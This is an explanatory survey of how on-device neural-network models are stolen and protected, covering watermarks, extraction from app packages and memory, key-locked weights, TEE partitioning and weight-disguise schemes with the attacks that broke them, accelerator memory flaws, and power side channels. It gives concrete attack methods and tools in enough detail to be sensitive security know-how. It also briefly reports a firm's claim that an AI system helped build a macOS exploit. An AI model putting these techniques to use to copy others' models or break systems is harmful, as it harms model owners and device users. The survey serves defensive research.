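Even a thief who can be identified can contest the evidence by adding a second watermark to the stolen model. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how two marks make the true owner's claim ambiguous, and why favouring whoever registered first fails if the thief did so. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) suggests that a judge could ask both sides for a working model with no mark, which only the owner should have. That test fails if the maker sold its first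 cameras with an unmarked classifier and added the mark in an update, because the thief could have an unmarked copy too. *TATTOOED* (2022) recommends registering copyright when inserting the mark, though this is advice from watermark designers rather than a court ruling.

### Prevention, robustness and proof

The three aims differ in what the maker still has after an attack, but they are easy to confuse because each is meant to "protect" the model.

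| Aim | Secrecy | Correct outputs | Availability | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention: encryption, TEEs, masking | Yes, until someone breaks the protection | Can stop tampering with the model, but not adversarial inputs | Not by itself | No |
| Robustness: training and testing against a white-box attacker | No | Yes, for the kinds of alteration tested | No | No |
| Proof: watermark and ownership records | No | No | No | Yes, if the mark survives and clearly belongs to the owner |

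*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a watermark's secret test inputs must produce answers unique to the marked model, or the owner may accuse an honest company whose model happens to be similar. But if the owner requires too close a match, small changes to a stolen model can hide the watermark.

Watermarking a model to prove ownership can make it less robust. Many watermarks consist of secret pictures with deliberately wrong labels, which the network memorises. According to *Reliable Model Watermarking*, this makes the network considerably more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. A door camera maker that watermarks its model this way could have better evidence against a competitor that copies it, but the camera could also be easier for an intruder to fool.

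Some designs use a watermark to control what runs on a device. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks language models on Arm-based hardware by copying randomly chosen layers into a TEE and looking for the vendor's mark. If the mark is missing, the device resets. Suppose a model has 32 layers, an attacker has replaced four, and each check samples four. One check misses all the replaced layers 57% of the time, but ten checks in a row miss them only 0.4% of the time. This process, called attestation, protects the vendor's hardware from unauthorised models. It relies on the TEE and a trusted operating system as well as the watermark.

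### Evidence that would change minds

In Athalye and Carlini's experience, defences that failed white-box attacks also tended to fail black-box ones, which is evidence against relying on hidden weights. Supporters of white-box testing would have reason to trust hidden weights if skilled attackers kept failing without them, despite knowing the architecture and training method, having plenty of queries, and designing their attacks for that particular model. They would also have reason to reconsider if robust training turned out to make a classifier too inaccurate or too large for use on a microcontroller.

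The strongest evidence against watermarking would be that marks disappear when thieves reuse models in ordinary ways. Huang, Zheng and colleagues already warn that converting a model to another format, or having an app alter its inputs and outputs, can disrupt the answers that reveal a mark. Critics of watermarking should soften their position if app stores or courts regularly acted on marks and the copies left the market. Counting the marked copies a store removed and the honest developers it wrongly accused would do more to settle this dispute than another laboratory test of whether a mark can be inserted.

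## Can a model be hidden from software on the same device?

Attackers can often copy an on-device model using software alone. Many developers ship the model as a file inside an application package, which anyone can download and unpack much like a zip archive. Even if the developer encrypted the file, the app has to decrypt it before it can use the weights, so an attacker can wait until the app runs and read the model from working memory.

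The second route is easier for a phone's owner, who can often take full control of the phone, than for a malicious app, which first needs a flaw that lets it past the operating system's protections. The door camera runs no third-party apps, but its maker probably publishes software updates. If an update contains the unencrypted classifier, people can get it without buying a camera.

### How many apps leave the file readable

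In 2019 Xu and colleagues unpacked 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 deep-learning models, according to Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*. Developers had encrypted 19.2% of those models and obfuscated 39.2% (made them hard to interpret, for example by stripping out all text). The rest were readable without further work. A larger study, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), covered three app stores and found that between 34% and 76% of models had no protection, depending on the store. One model appeared in more than 80 apps.

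Nayan and colleagues ran the 2021 study's extraction tool, ModelXray, on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. The tool recovered 48.81% of all models in readable form, but only 33.83% of the distinct ones. The success rate rose over the four years, even though more protections had become available.

The two percentages differ because the readable models were reused more often. Each appeared about eight times on average, compared with about four times for each of the others. Some of the widely reused models may be public, so nobody needs to steal them. But if a supplier licenses the same model to 80 app developers, any one of them can expose it by failing to protect it.

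Nayan and colleagues suspect that developers lack suitable tools. Most available protections work only with one vendor's products, and the few developed by researchers focus on Google's TensorFlow framework, which about 7% of the models in the collection used.

Protecting models on phones matters more when they are language models, which can cost millions of dollars to develop. *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites an earlier study for the claim that most apps leave their models completely unprotected, though Nayan and colleagues' figures suggest that "most" is slightly too strong. *FlexServe* (2026) lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma among the models small enough for phones. Anyone can download these, so a developer who uses one unchanged has no secret weights to protect. The valuable part is the further training that adapts such a model to a task like financial analysis.

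### Reading the model from memory

File encryption adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 in 0.02 seconds. Decryption time grows in proportion to file size, so a 5 MB classifier would need about a tenth of a second, and only when the app loads it. Managing the key is harder. Some developers had shipped it in the same package as the encrypted model, where a thief could take both.

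Storing the key securely doesn't protect the decrypted copy of the model. The 2021 researchers also built ModelXtractor, which inserts code into a running app to find the memory that the neural-network software reads. It recovered models even when developers had applied three layers of encryption.

Nayan and colleagues had much less success with ModelXtractor. Their collection contained only 27 different encrypted models in formats it could handle. They picked ten at random and didn't recover a single complete, useful model. Some apps resisted the inserted code, and others never ran their model during the test. Several required a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps required a local bank account.

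This is weak evidence that encryption works. A competitor in the right country could get past the registration screen, and ten apps is a small sample. If the tool worked on one app in four, it would still fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time. The result shows how much labour it takes to extract models from memory. ModelXray can go through 210,000 packages without anyone opening an app, whereas ModelXtractor needs a person to get each app to the point where it uses its model. Encryption is therefore a good defence against someone collecting models in bulk, but a poor one against a competitor who specifically wants the door camera's classifier and can work on it for weeks.

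### Which published attacks other people could repeat

Nayan and colleagues also checked whether published attacks and defences still worked. Two graduate students in cybersecurity had up to a week to make each project's code produce the results in its paper. A count of the study's list shows that they reproduced 8 of 25 attacks.

| What the attack uses | Attacks listed | Code available | Reproduced |
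|---|---|---|---|
| Model file or working memory | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Side channels, memory traffic or induced memory errors | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| The model's answers | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Fifteen of the other 17 had no public code, so the students couldn't test them. The remaining two had code that the students couldn't get to work. They reproduced 16 of the 25 defences.

Repeating a paper's own experiment was much easier than attacking a model from a real app. The researchers tried five of the attack tools on models from their collection, and only ModelXray, which reads files, recovered any. ModelXtractor failed as described above. The side-channel tool failed because of incompatible log files, and the tool that induces memory errors supported only four outdated hardware architectures. The tool that learns from a model's answers couldn't load any of the eight models in the format it needs. Two defences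 that alter a model's answers also failed to load models from real apps. Much of this is due to unmaintained research code, which a determined attacker could rewrite, but it means the evidence from real products is strongest for the simplest attack, reading files.

### Models inside compiled programs

A developer can avoid shipping a model file by converting the model into source code. Tools such as m2cgen do this for some kinds of model, in C, Java and other languages, and a compiler then builds the weights into the program. Someone who unpacks the app finds no recognisable model, but the program still contains the weights as constants and still has to apply the layers in the right order. *DnD* (2022) describes a decompiler that works backwards from a compiled program to recover a network's structure and weights, and it supports several families of processor.

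ModelObfuscator combines this approach with disguise. It moves the weights from the model file into a custom version of the software that runs the network, gives each operation a random name and adds connections that have no effect. Song and colleagues, whose own scheme locks a model with a user key, tested ModelObfuscator against a tool that inspects the program as it runs, and the tool extracted 97.76% of the weights. Random names confuse someone reading the file, but the real weights still have to be in memory when the processor multiplies by them.

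A thief with the weights may still struggle to use them. They need to know how the app prepares its input and what each output means, and both are often in the app's code instead of the model. A door camera might crop and brighten each picture before classifying it, and label the three outputs only 0, 1 and 2. (Models built only for inference are a smaller obstacle, because tools such as REOM can convert them into a form that suits white-box attacks.)

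*DeMistify* (2024) uses the model within the app instead of extracting it. The tool finds the code that loads and runs the model, then generates a script that makes the app run the model on the attacker's own inputs. The app does all the decryption and preparation itself. In a test on 1,511 popular apps with on-device models, the tool succeeded with 1,250 (83%).

*DeMistify*'s success rate is much higher than ModelXtractor's, but the two tools produce different things. *DeMistify* gives a thief a working service inside someone else's app, which a competitor can't build into a camera. It would be more useful to an intruder who wants to test pictures on the model, or to someone collecting its outputs to train a substitute.

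### Weights that need a key

Another way to make a stolen file useless is to change the weights so that the network works only with a secret. Song and colleagues do this by changing the scale of some layers. With the common choice of *f* that sets negative sums to zero, any positive number α satisfies

$$f(\alpha z) = \alpha f(z)$$

The owner can therefore multiply one layer's weights and constants by α, which shrinks its outputs, and undo the change later in the network by multiplying by 1/α. The scheme splits that correction into two factors:

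$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = r_{\text{emb}} \times r_{\text{key}}$$

The first factor is part of the shipped model. The second comes in a separate encrypted file, which the software can open only with the user's key. Suppose α is 0.2, so the correction is 5. If the key factor is 20, the factor in the model is 0.25, since 0.25 × 20 = 5. Anyone who runs the model without the key factor gets values from that layer that are 20 times too small, and the error carries into the layers after it.

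Many networks for small devices also cap their activations, often at 6. The correction still works if the software applies the cap again afterwards. For example, a value of 10 that has been shrunk to 2 passes the first cap unchanged. The correction restores it to 10, and the second cap reduces it to 6, as in the original network.

The researchers tested this on six image classifiers, and with the right key their average accuracy changed by only 0.01 percentage points. The tool that had extracted 97.76% of the weights from models protected by ModelObfuscator extracted 48.9% here. That comparison overstates the protection, because a thief doesn't need the original weights. The scaled layers and their corrections together compute the same answers, so a copy of all of them, including the key factors, works as well as the original. The key also made no difference to how much the tool extracted,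 which was still 48.9% without it.

They also tested whether a thief could guess the key factors, which lie between 10 and 50. The guesses needn't be exact, since ResNet-56, a medium-sized classifier, kept at least 90% of its accuracy with all the factors anywhere from 4.8% too low to 3.2% too high. About 20 well-spaced guesses therefore cover the whole range for a model with one shared factor, and a simple search with 53 tries succeeded in all three trials.

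Ten separate factors with 20 guesses each make about ten trillion combinations, but a search that adjusted its guesses according to the model's errors succeeded within 2,000 tries in all three trials. A partly correct set of factors gives partly correct answers, so the thief can tell when they are getting closer, which ciphers are designed to prevent.

The finest version of the scheme has 352 factors on ResNet-56, and the search never exceeded 2.9% accuracy against it. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the researchers allowed only 2,000 tries and 100 labelled pictures, whereas a thief working on their own computer can make as many tries as they like. The search also used only the model's errors, while a thief would have its scaled weights too.

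A customer who bought the door camera does not need to guess, because the camera must hold a valid key to work, and its software decrypts the factors into memory every time it uses the model. Song and colleagues leave protecting the factors during use to future work. Their scheme is better suited to protecting a file that leaks to an outsider who has never had a key.

The obfuscation also increased average inference time from 209 to 391 milliseconds, and the key accounted for only about 1 millisecond of the increase. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, took 21% longer, while ResNet-56 took more than twice as long. All these measurements come from a workstation. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a survey by Huckelberry and colleagues found obfuscation too demanding for microcontrollers, and secure boot and read-out protection more practical. The STM32N6 has more computing power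 than most of the chips in that survey, so someone would have to measure the delay on the camera itself.

In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020), Chakraborty and colleagues put the key in the chip instead. They train the network with the key in effect, and each bit of the key controls whether the chip reverses the sign of certain sums. The published weights work properly only on a chip that makes the same reversals. Software never has to handle the key, which is an advantage over keeping it in memory. However, every chip that runs the model needs the same key, so a thief who extracts it from one chip can use the model anywhere. Anyone who buys an authorised chip can also run the model on it.

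The protections differ mainly in where a complete working model first becomes available to a thief.

| Protection | What the thief finds in the package | Where the usable model appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model | In the package |
| File encryption | An unreadable file, sometimes with its key | In memory after decryption |
| Conversion to compiled code | Weights scattered through a program | In the program itself, after decompilation |
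| Renaming and disguise, as in ModelObfuscator | A misleading model file and custom software | In memory during inference |
| User key, as in Song and colleagues' scheme | Scaled weights without the key factors | In memory once the software has decrypted the factors |
| Hardware key, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' scheme | Weights that work only with the key | Inside the authorised chip |

### Attacks from another app

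An owner can tamper with their own phone, but a malicious app has to break the operating system's barriers first. These have many weak points. *FlexServe* notes that Android relies on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. An attacker who takes over the kernel can read a language model's weights as it runs, together with the user's messages. Control can also come from below the operating system. The New Indian Express reported in May 2026 that Kaspersky had found a flaw in the start-up code of several Qualcomm phone chips that could expose stored data and in some cases give an attacker full control. (Researchers have even broken into a car's computer by briefly disturbing its power supply.)

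AI accelerators offer another way round these barriers. For speed, manufacturers let the accelerator read and write the device's main memory directly. Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, studied what happens if a malicious app exploits this access. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because the attacker gets a more privileged component to do something the attacker is not allowed to do directly.

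Danduri, in a talk also titled *Speed Kills*, uses an NXP chip to explain the problem. On the main processor, each running program has its own page tables, which determine the memory it can reach. The accelerator has one set of page tables for all programs. When it receives a command, it has no record of which program sent the command or which memory that program may use. A malicious app can therefore submit a command that refers to another program's memory, and the accelerator carries it out.

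*Speed Kills* examined seven accelerators, from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six of them. It estimates that the flaw affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the work, and the flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-66425.

The finding concerns privileged operations in general, and the researchers don't claim to have stolen models this way. But Danduri warns that programs can still interfere with each other's data even if the manufacturer protects the kernel's memory. That data includes any decrypted model in another app's memory, and an app that can read the model wouldn't need its encryption key.

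Danduri proposes checking whether the program may use the memory before the accelerator accesses it, which slowed the system by about 15% in a simulation. Danduri also suggests that the kernel's driver could inspect each command first, although manufacturers might then have to disclose how their closed-source software builds those commands. Only the manufacturer, not an app developer, can make either change.

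The danger is smaller for the door camera. STMicroelectronics isn't among the seven vendors, and an attacker would first have to get malicious code onto a device that normally runs only the maker's software. On a phone, persuading the user to install an app may be enough.

### Whether AI agents have made copying easier

Extracting a model from memory is slow because each app needs a skilled person, so an AI agent that could do some of this work would remove much of the protection that encryption now offers. The evidence from 2026 is only indirect. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) tests whether six language models can detect obfuscated app code and identify the technique used. Four of the models run entirely on the analyst's own hardware. Detecting obfuscation is a useful first step, but it is much easier than removing it.

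*Speed Kills* comes closer to a real attack. It presents DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a language model alongside conventional program analysis to gather the information needed to attack each accelerator. This shows that a language model can be part of successful work on seven different products, but it doesn't show how many hours the model saved.

Someone who controls the operating system can usually read a decrypted model from memory, so an exploit against the operating system can expose the model. According to The New Indian Express, the security firm Calif said that Anthropic's Mythos system helped researchers develop a working exploit against macOS protections within five days. This is the firm's own account, and it involves a computer rather than a phone or camera.

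A direct test would measure how long analysts take to recover models from the same set of apps with and without an agent. Nayan and colleagues' ten encrypted models would be a good starting point, because an agent might be able to find where a model begins and ends in memory, which the tool had trouble doing. The banking apps would still require a local bank account.

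## Can a protected area of the chip keep a model secret?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent an attacker from reading a decrypted model, even if they control the operating system. If the whole network ran inside the TEE, the attacker would see only its outputs, though they might still use those to train a copy. Few devices can run a whole network in a TEE at a reasonable speed, so most designs run part of the computation outside it, and attackers have concentrated on that part.

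### How TrustZone separates two worlds

The two worlds of Arm's TrustZone take turns running on the same processor. On phones and edge computers, Linux or Android runs in the Normal World, and a small separate operating system runs in the Secure World. Normal World software can request a service from the Secure World with a special instruction, but the hardware blocks it from accessing secure memory. Microcontrollers have a simpler version, TrustZone-M, in which secure code marks each region of memory as secure or non-secure. As Kiri and colleagues explain, non-secure software can enter the Secure World only at a few fixed points, so malware can't jump into the middle of a secure routine and skip its checks.

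The Secure World offers little protection if an attacker can replace its software, so it depends on secure boot. When the chip starts, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into it. This program uses a key stored in write-once fuses to check the signature on the next piece of software. That software then checks the piece after it, and so on until the Secure World is running.

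The device may then have to prove its state to the model's owner through remote attestation. The owner's server sends a fresh random number. The Secure World computes a short digest of the installed software, then signs the digest and the random number with a key that only this device holds. The server checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the approved software. It sends the key that decrypts the model only if both checks pass.

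A door camera that must start without an internet connection can't do this every time. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) instead burn a secret into the device's fuses before delivery. The Secure World derives the decryption key from that secret.

### Why the whole network rarely goes inside

Secure memory is scarce on small chips. The NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, the microcontroller board that Kiri and colleagues used, has 64 KB of secure working memory, less than the 76 KB that even their small image classifier takes up. The door camera's 5 MB classifier is about 80 times the size of that memory.

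Larger chips have more room, but running a model in the protected area is still slow. A program in OP-TEE, a widely used operating system for the Secure World, can run only one thread, and accelerators usually belong to the Normal World. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown on a laptop with an Nvidia graphics processor and SGX, Intel's TEE. Their figures imply that running a whole network in the TEE took roughly 20 to 40 times as long as running it unprotected on the graphics processor.

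Vandenberghe and colleagues still run the whole model inside the protected area. They compile it to WebAssembly, a portable program format, and run it in OP-TEE on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin. Their approach was 22% slower than an application rewritten by hand for OP-TEE, and it added 6% to the inference time of an AI model. These figures measure the slowdown from using WebAssembly to avoid a rewrite and don't include the slowdown from leaving the Jetson's graphics processor idle.

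Moving the network's software into the Secure World also makes the Secure World easier to attack. On the board that Kiri and colleagues used, the secure code would total 34,865 lines, most of them in a library for neural-network arithmetic. A bug in that library could expose the device's keys and update mechanism, which are in the same protected area.

### Splitting the network or disguising it

DarkneTZ keeps only the last few layers of a network in the TEE. The other layers have no protection, so a thief can copy them exactly and train replacements for the protected ones, using the device's outputs as labels.

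ShadowNet disguises the weights of the convolutional layers and sends them to a processor outside the TEE. That processor multiplies the input by the disguised weights, and then the TEE corrects the result and applies the simple function *f*. For example, if the TEE has tripled one row of weights (the weights of one unit), it divides that row's sum by three.

The correction must take much less computation than the multiplication it replaces, which limits how well the weights can be disguised. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, consider adding an independent random number to every weight. This would hide the weights well, but the TEE would have to multiply the input by all those random numbers to remove their effect. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that takes a million multiplications, as many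 as the layer itself. Undoing a change of scale takes only 1,000 divisions, and undoing a shuffle takes no arithmetic.

Designers have therefore chosen disguises that need little computation. Zhou and colleagues show that seven published schemes use just four operations: changing a small fraction of the weights, adding multiples of a few secret rows, rescaling rows and shuffling rows.

TEESlice avoids the problem by separating the private part of the model before training. The developer leaves a public model, whose weights a thief could download anyway, outside the TEE and trains small private additions that run inside it. If the developer split the network after training, the private pictures would already have influenced the layers on both sides.

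The extra training can lower or raise a model's accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that, on a standard set of small colour photographs, TEESlice reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 95.3% to 93.5%, but raised that of the older AlexNet from 82.2% to 84.7%. The private additions sit in many layers, so data must pass in and out of the TEE repeatedly, which takes time.

### Comparing disguised weights with a public model

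Fine-tuning a public model (training it further on private data) usually changes each weight only slightly, so a thief can use the public version to work out weights that have been disguised.

Suppose one unit in the public model has the weights (0.2, −0.4, 0.1). Fine-tuning changes them to (0.21, −0.39, 0.10), and the TEE triples them and shuffles the layer. Somewhere in unprotected memory there is now a row containing (0.63, −1.17, 0.30). To find out which public row it came from, the thief calculates the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two rows point in the same direction:

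$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{0.624}{\sqrt{0.21\times 1.8558}}\approx 0.9996$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of the two rows' lengths, so tripling a row doesn't change the answer. Another public row, such as (−0.3, 0.1, 0.4), scores −0.27, so the match is clear. Unrelated rows of three numbers could match by chance, but rows in real networks often have hundreds, which makes this less likely.

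The thief can also estimate the scale. Zhou and colleagues' formula divides 0.624 by the sum of the squares of the public weights, 0.21, to get 2.97. Dividing the disguised row by 2.97 gives (0.212, −0.394, 0.101), with every weight about 1% too large. The thief has recovered the private fine-tuning as well as the public starting point.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), from the group behind TEESlice, had already questioned the security of partial shielding. *Game of Arrows* (2025) introduced ArrowMatch, an attack that matches rows by comparing their directions. The attacker then corrects the rows' lengths using data labelled by the protected model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArrowMatch exposed five widely used schemes.

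*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from seeing disguised weights. The attacker had up to 10% of the training data and could read everything outside the TEE. The paper compared the accuracy of the attacker's stolen copy with that of a copy trained only on the model's answers. Without protection, the stolen copy was on average 2.60 times as accurate. ShadowNet reduced this ratio to 1.95, removing only about two-fifths of the attacker's advantage. GroupCover, a later scheme that mixes weights more thoroughly, reduced it to 1.14.

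This attack depends on a closely related public model. If the door camera's maker had trained its classifier from scratch, a thief would have no public rows to compare, and even simple rescaling and shuffling would be harder to undo.

### A mask that every row shares

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret row to each row in a layer. If the secret row is (2, 1, 2) and the TEE adds half of it to the disguised row above, the result is (1.63, −0.67, 1.30), whose similarity to the public row is only 0.72. The TEE can correct for the added rows with little computation because it needs to multiply the input by only one secret row. Against this defence, ArrowMatch did little better than an attack that used only the model's answers.

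In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio. All the masks point in the same direction, so the disguised rows vary much more in that direction than in any other. The attacker finds the direction with a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then removes the part of each row that lies in it from both the public and the disguised weights. In the example, the public row becomes (0.156, −0.422, 0.056) and the disguised one (0.477, −1.247, 0.147), which brings their similarity back up to 0.9998.

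ArrowRevelio needs only the public model and the disguised weights, and no answers from the device. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92% of the rows. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

Adding more secret rows improves protection, but correcting for them soon takes more computation than the layer itself. On BERT-base, a small language model, Liu and colleagues found that 512 secret rows reduced agreement with the original to 48%, which is no better than guessing because the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, correcting for that many rows takes about 786,000 multiplications, while the layer itself needs only 590,000.

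ArrowCloak's designers also claimed to have proved mathematically that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies some modern encryption. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. They instead rewrote ArrowCloak to look like that problem, which proves little because easy problems can also be written to look like hard ones. Liu and colleagues found other gaps, including an error in how the argument converts the weights to whole numbers.

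Changing the disguise regularly may even help a thief. Many schemes do this to stop anyone studying one version for long, but each new version gives the attacker another look at the same weights. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, uses four versions to separate the weights from their disguise. They report that it also works on ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO. Their attacker also has a public version of the model and labelled data equal to at most 1% of the original training set. They propose two stronger disguises that mix rows or columns of the weights. These reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to about that of copies trained only on the model's answers, but they tested the disguises only against Collapse and don't claim to stop every attack.

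### Disguising the whole calculation

Amulet uses much denser mixing than these schemes. It makes this affordable by not undoing the disguise after every layer. It multiplies each layer's weights on both sides by random matrices (tables of numbers). Leaving out some notation, layer *i* becomes

$$\tilde W_i = Q_{i-1}^{-1}\,W_i\,Q_i$$

The layer's input is already multiplied by $Q_{i-1}$, which cancels the inverse at the front. The output comes out multiplied by $Q_i$, ready for the next layer. A graphics processor can therefore run the whole network on disguised numbers, and the TEE only has to disguise the input at the start and recover the answer at the end.

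The function *f* complicates this, because setting negative numbers to zero gives the wrong result when the numbers are mixed together. Amulet therefore switches to a disguise that only shuffles the numbers and multiplies them by positive numbers, applies *f*, and then switches back.

Mao and colleagues found that inference on their laptop took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as with unprotected models. Storage for ResNet-50, an image classifier, grew from 90 MB to 266 MB. The TEE must also prepare new random numbers for every inference, which took 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 and 0.7 seconds for BERT-base. Amulet can do this while the device is idle, but a battery-powered camera would still use energy on it.

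Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, but this can't be strictly true, because a layer whose weights were all zero would still be all zero after mixing. More generally, the mixing preserves a matrix's rank, which is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The leak is probably harmless in most trained networks. But ArrowCloak also had a mathematical argument behind it, so it would be wise to see how Amulet withstands independent attacks before relying on the proof.

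*MirageNet* describes ConvShatter, a scheme that protects convolutional layers. It subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each real filter (a small set of weights that slides across the picture), then adds decoy filters and shuffles them all. ConvShatter ran at 71% of the speed of a baseline that combined a TEE with a graphics processor, compared with 56% for GroupCover.

Zheng and colleagues report that copies stolen from models protected by ConvShatter were 0.56 times as accurate as copies trained on the models' answers alone. This figure exaggerates the protection, since a thief who found the disguised weights unhelpful could ignore them and use only the answers.

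The published algorithm may also have a weakness, because it subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer, which leaves the difference between any two filters unchanged. A thief who had dealt with the decoys and the shuffling might be able to compare these differences with those in a public model, but none of the attacks in the paper uses this comparison. The paper also looks unfinished, since its abstract gives a 16% reduction in overhead followed by a note to replace this with the actual value.

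### Locking the memory instead

VECODI, a system by Kiri and colleagues, keeps the inference software in the Normal World but marks the private weights as secure whenever the network isn't running. For each inference, a small piece of secure code turns off interrupts (signals that let other software take over the processor), unlocks the memory holding the weights, runs the network and locks the memory again. The chip has only one processor core, so no other software can run while the weights are readable. A bug in the inference software can't expose the keys in the Secure World. VECODI adds only 1,523 lines of code there.

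VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference that took 1.16 seconds, or 0.07%. This excludes the 230 milliseconds needed to sign a proof of the result, which the researchers argue a comparable system would need too. A door camera that used this method on the same board would not respond to its doorbell button for more than a second during each inference.

In the test, about half the model stayed unencrypted, so a thief could copy all but its last three layers. The design also lets the maker encrypt the whole model. The published timings suggest that preparing the 76 KB model would then take about 140 milliseconds instead of 77, probably once per session.

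Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture provides a similar separate environment, called a realm, on more powerful processors. Kiri and colleagues compare their environment to a realm for cheap chips, which lack the virtual memory that many designs for larger processors rely on.

The costs in the table aren't directly comparable, because each team used a different baseline.

| System | Test device | Model data outside the TEE | Measured cost | What the TEE is assumed to withstand |
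|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly in OP-TEE | Jetson AGX Orin | Encrypted file only | 22% slower than a hand-written port; 6% more inference time for an AI model | All software attacks, but not physical ones |
| Amulet | Laptop with Intel SGX and an Nvidia graphics processor | All weights, disguised | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected inference time | Any attempt to read its memory; other defences must handle side channels |
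| ConvShatter | Not named | Disguised convolutional weights | 71% of the baseline's speed | Everything |
| VECODI | NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q | About half the weights, readable | 0.07% more inference time, plus 230 ms for a signed proof | All software attacks, but not physical ones |

### When the protected area fails

All four designs depend on a TEE that works as intended, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways around isolation on devices. Bugs in the secure software can cause this, and so can mistakes in the settings, because some components can read memory without going through the processor. VECODI needs a controller that blocks those components from protected regions. A badly timed restart can also leave decrypted weights in ordinary memory, so Kiri and colleagues recommend erasing that memory when the device starts.

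Physical attacks are harder to rule out. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so a probe may be able to read even the secure region if that region is in a separate chip. Kiri and colleagues cite research that defeats TrustZone-M's protections by deliberately causing several hardware faults, and Mao and colleagues cite side-channel attacks on neural networks inside TEEs. Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude all such attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two recent physical attacks on TEEs.

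A thief who extracts a camera's attestation key can answer the server's challenge from their own computer, and the server will send them the key to the model.

Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for a phone app whose developer mainly worries about malware, but not for a door camera that a competitor can buy.

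## Can power and electromagnetic measurements recover a model?

A competitor who buys a door camera can measure its chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions while it classifies pictures, even if encryption and a TEE protect the weights from software. Researchers have recovered the architectures of full-size networks from such measurements. Weights are much harder to recover, and the best-documented attack on a full-size network obtained only those in the first two layers.

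### Why a chip's power use depends on its data

A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire and draws extra current when it changes that voltage. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) describes the effect on the ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit microcontroller. Before each instruction, the chip resets its data wires to zero. The current it then draws to load a value depends on how many wires it must raise, which equals the number of ones in the value's binary form (its Hamming weight). Loading 7, or 00000111, raises three wires, while loading 8, or 00001000, raises one.

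Other parts of a chip overwrite an old value directly with a new one, so the current depends on how many bits change. This number is called the Hamming distance. For example, replacing 7 with 8 changes four bits. Changing currents also produce a magnetic field, so an attacker can hold a small probe near the chip instead of wiring into its power supply.

### Reading the architecture

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) distinguishes simple analysis, in which the attacker reads one or a few recordings almost by eye, from differential analysis, which applies statistics to many recordings. Simple analysis is often enough to recover the architecture, because each layer repeats the same kind of operation many times and leaves a visible pattern.

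On the ATmega328P, Batina and colleagues could count the six units in a layer by looking at one recording. They identified the activation function *f* by timing it. ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, took about 6 microseconds, while softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, took about 814. Sigmoid and tanh both averaged between 185 and 190 microseconds, but the shortest time was 52 for tanh and 152 for sigmoid.

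Counting units this way doesn't work on a graphics processor, which calculates many at once, but the measurements still differ between layers. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered detailed architectures with a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics processor's power cable.

Attackers usually narrow the search by assuming that the network follows common designs. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, tested the assumption that filters are square. On a 224×224-pixel image, a 2×2 filter fits in 223 × 223 = 49,729 positions and a 1×4 filter in 224 × 221 = 49,504. Both need four multiplications per position, so the total number of multiplications differs by only 0.5%. The side-channel recordings of the two filters looked almost identical, differing only slightly in timing. An attacker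 who never considers a 1×4 filter would probably infer the wrong shape, which could ruin any later attempt to recover the weights.

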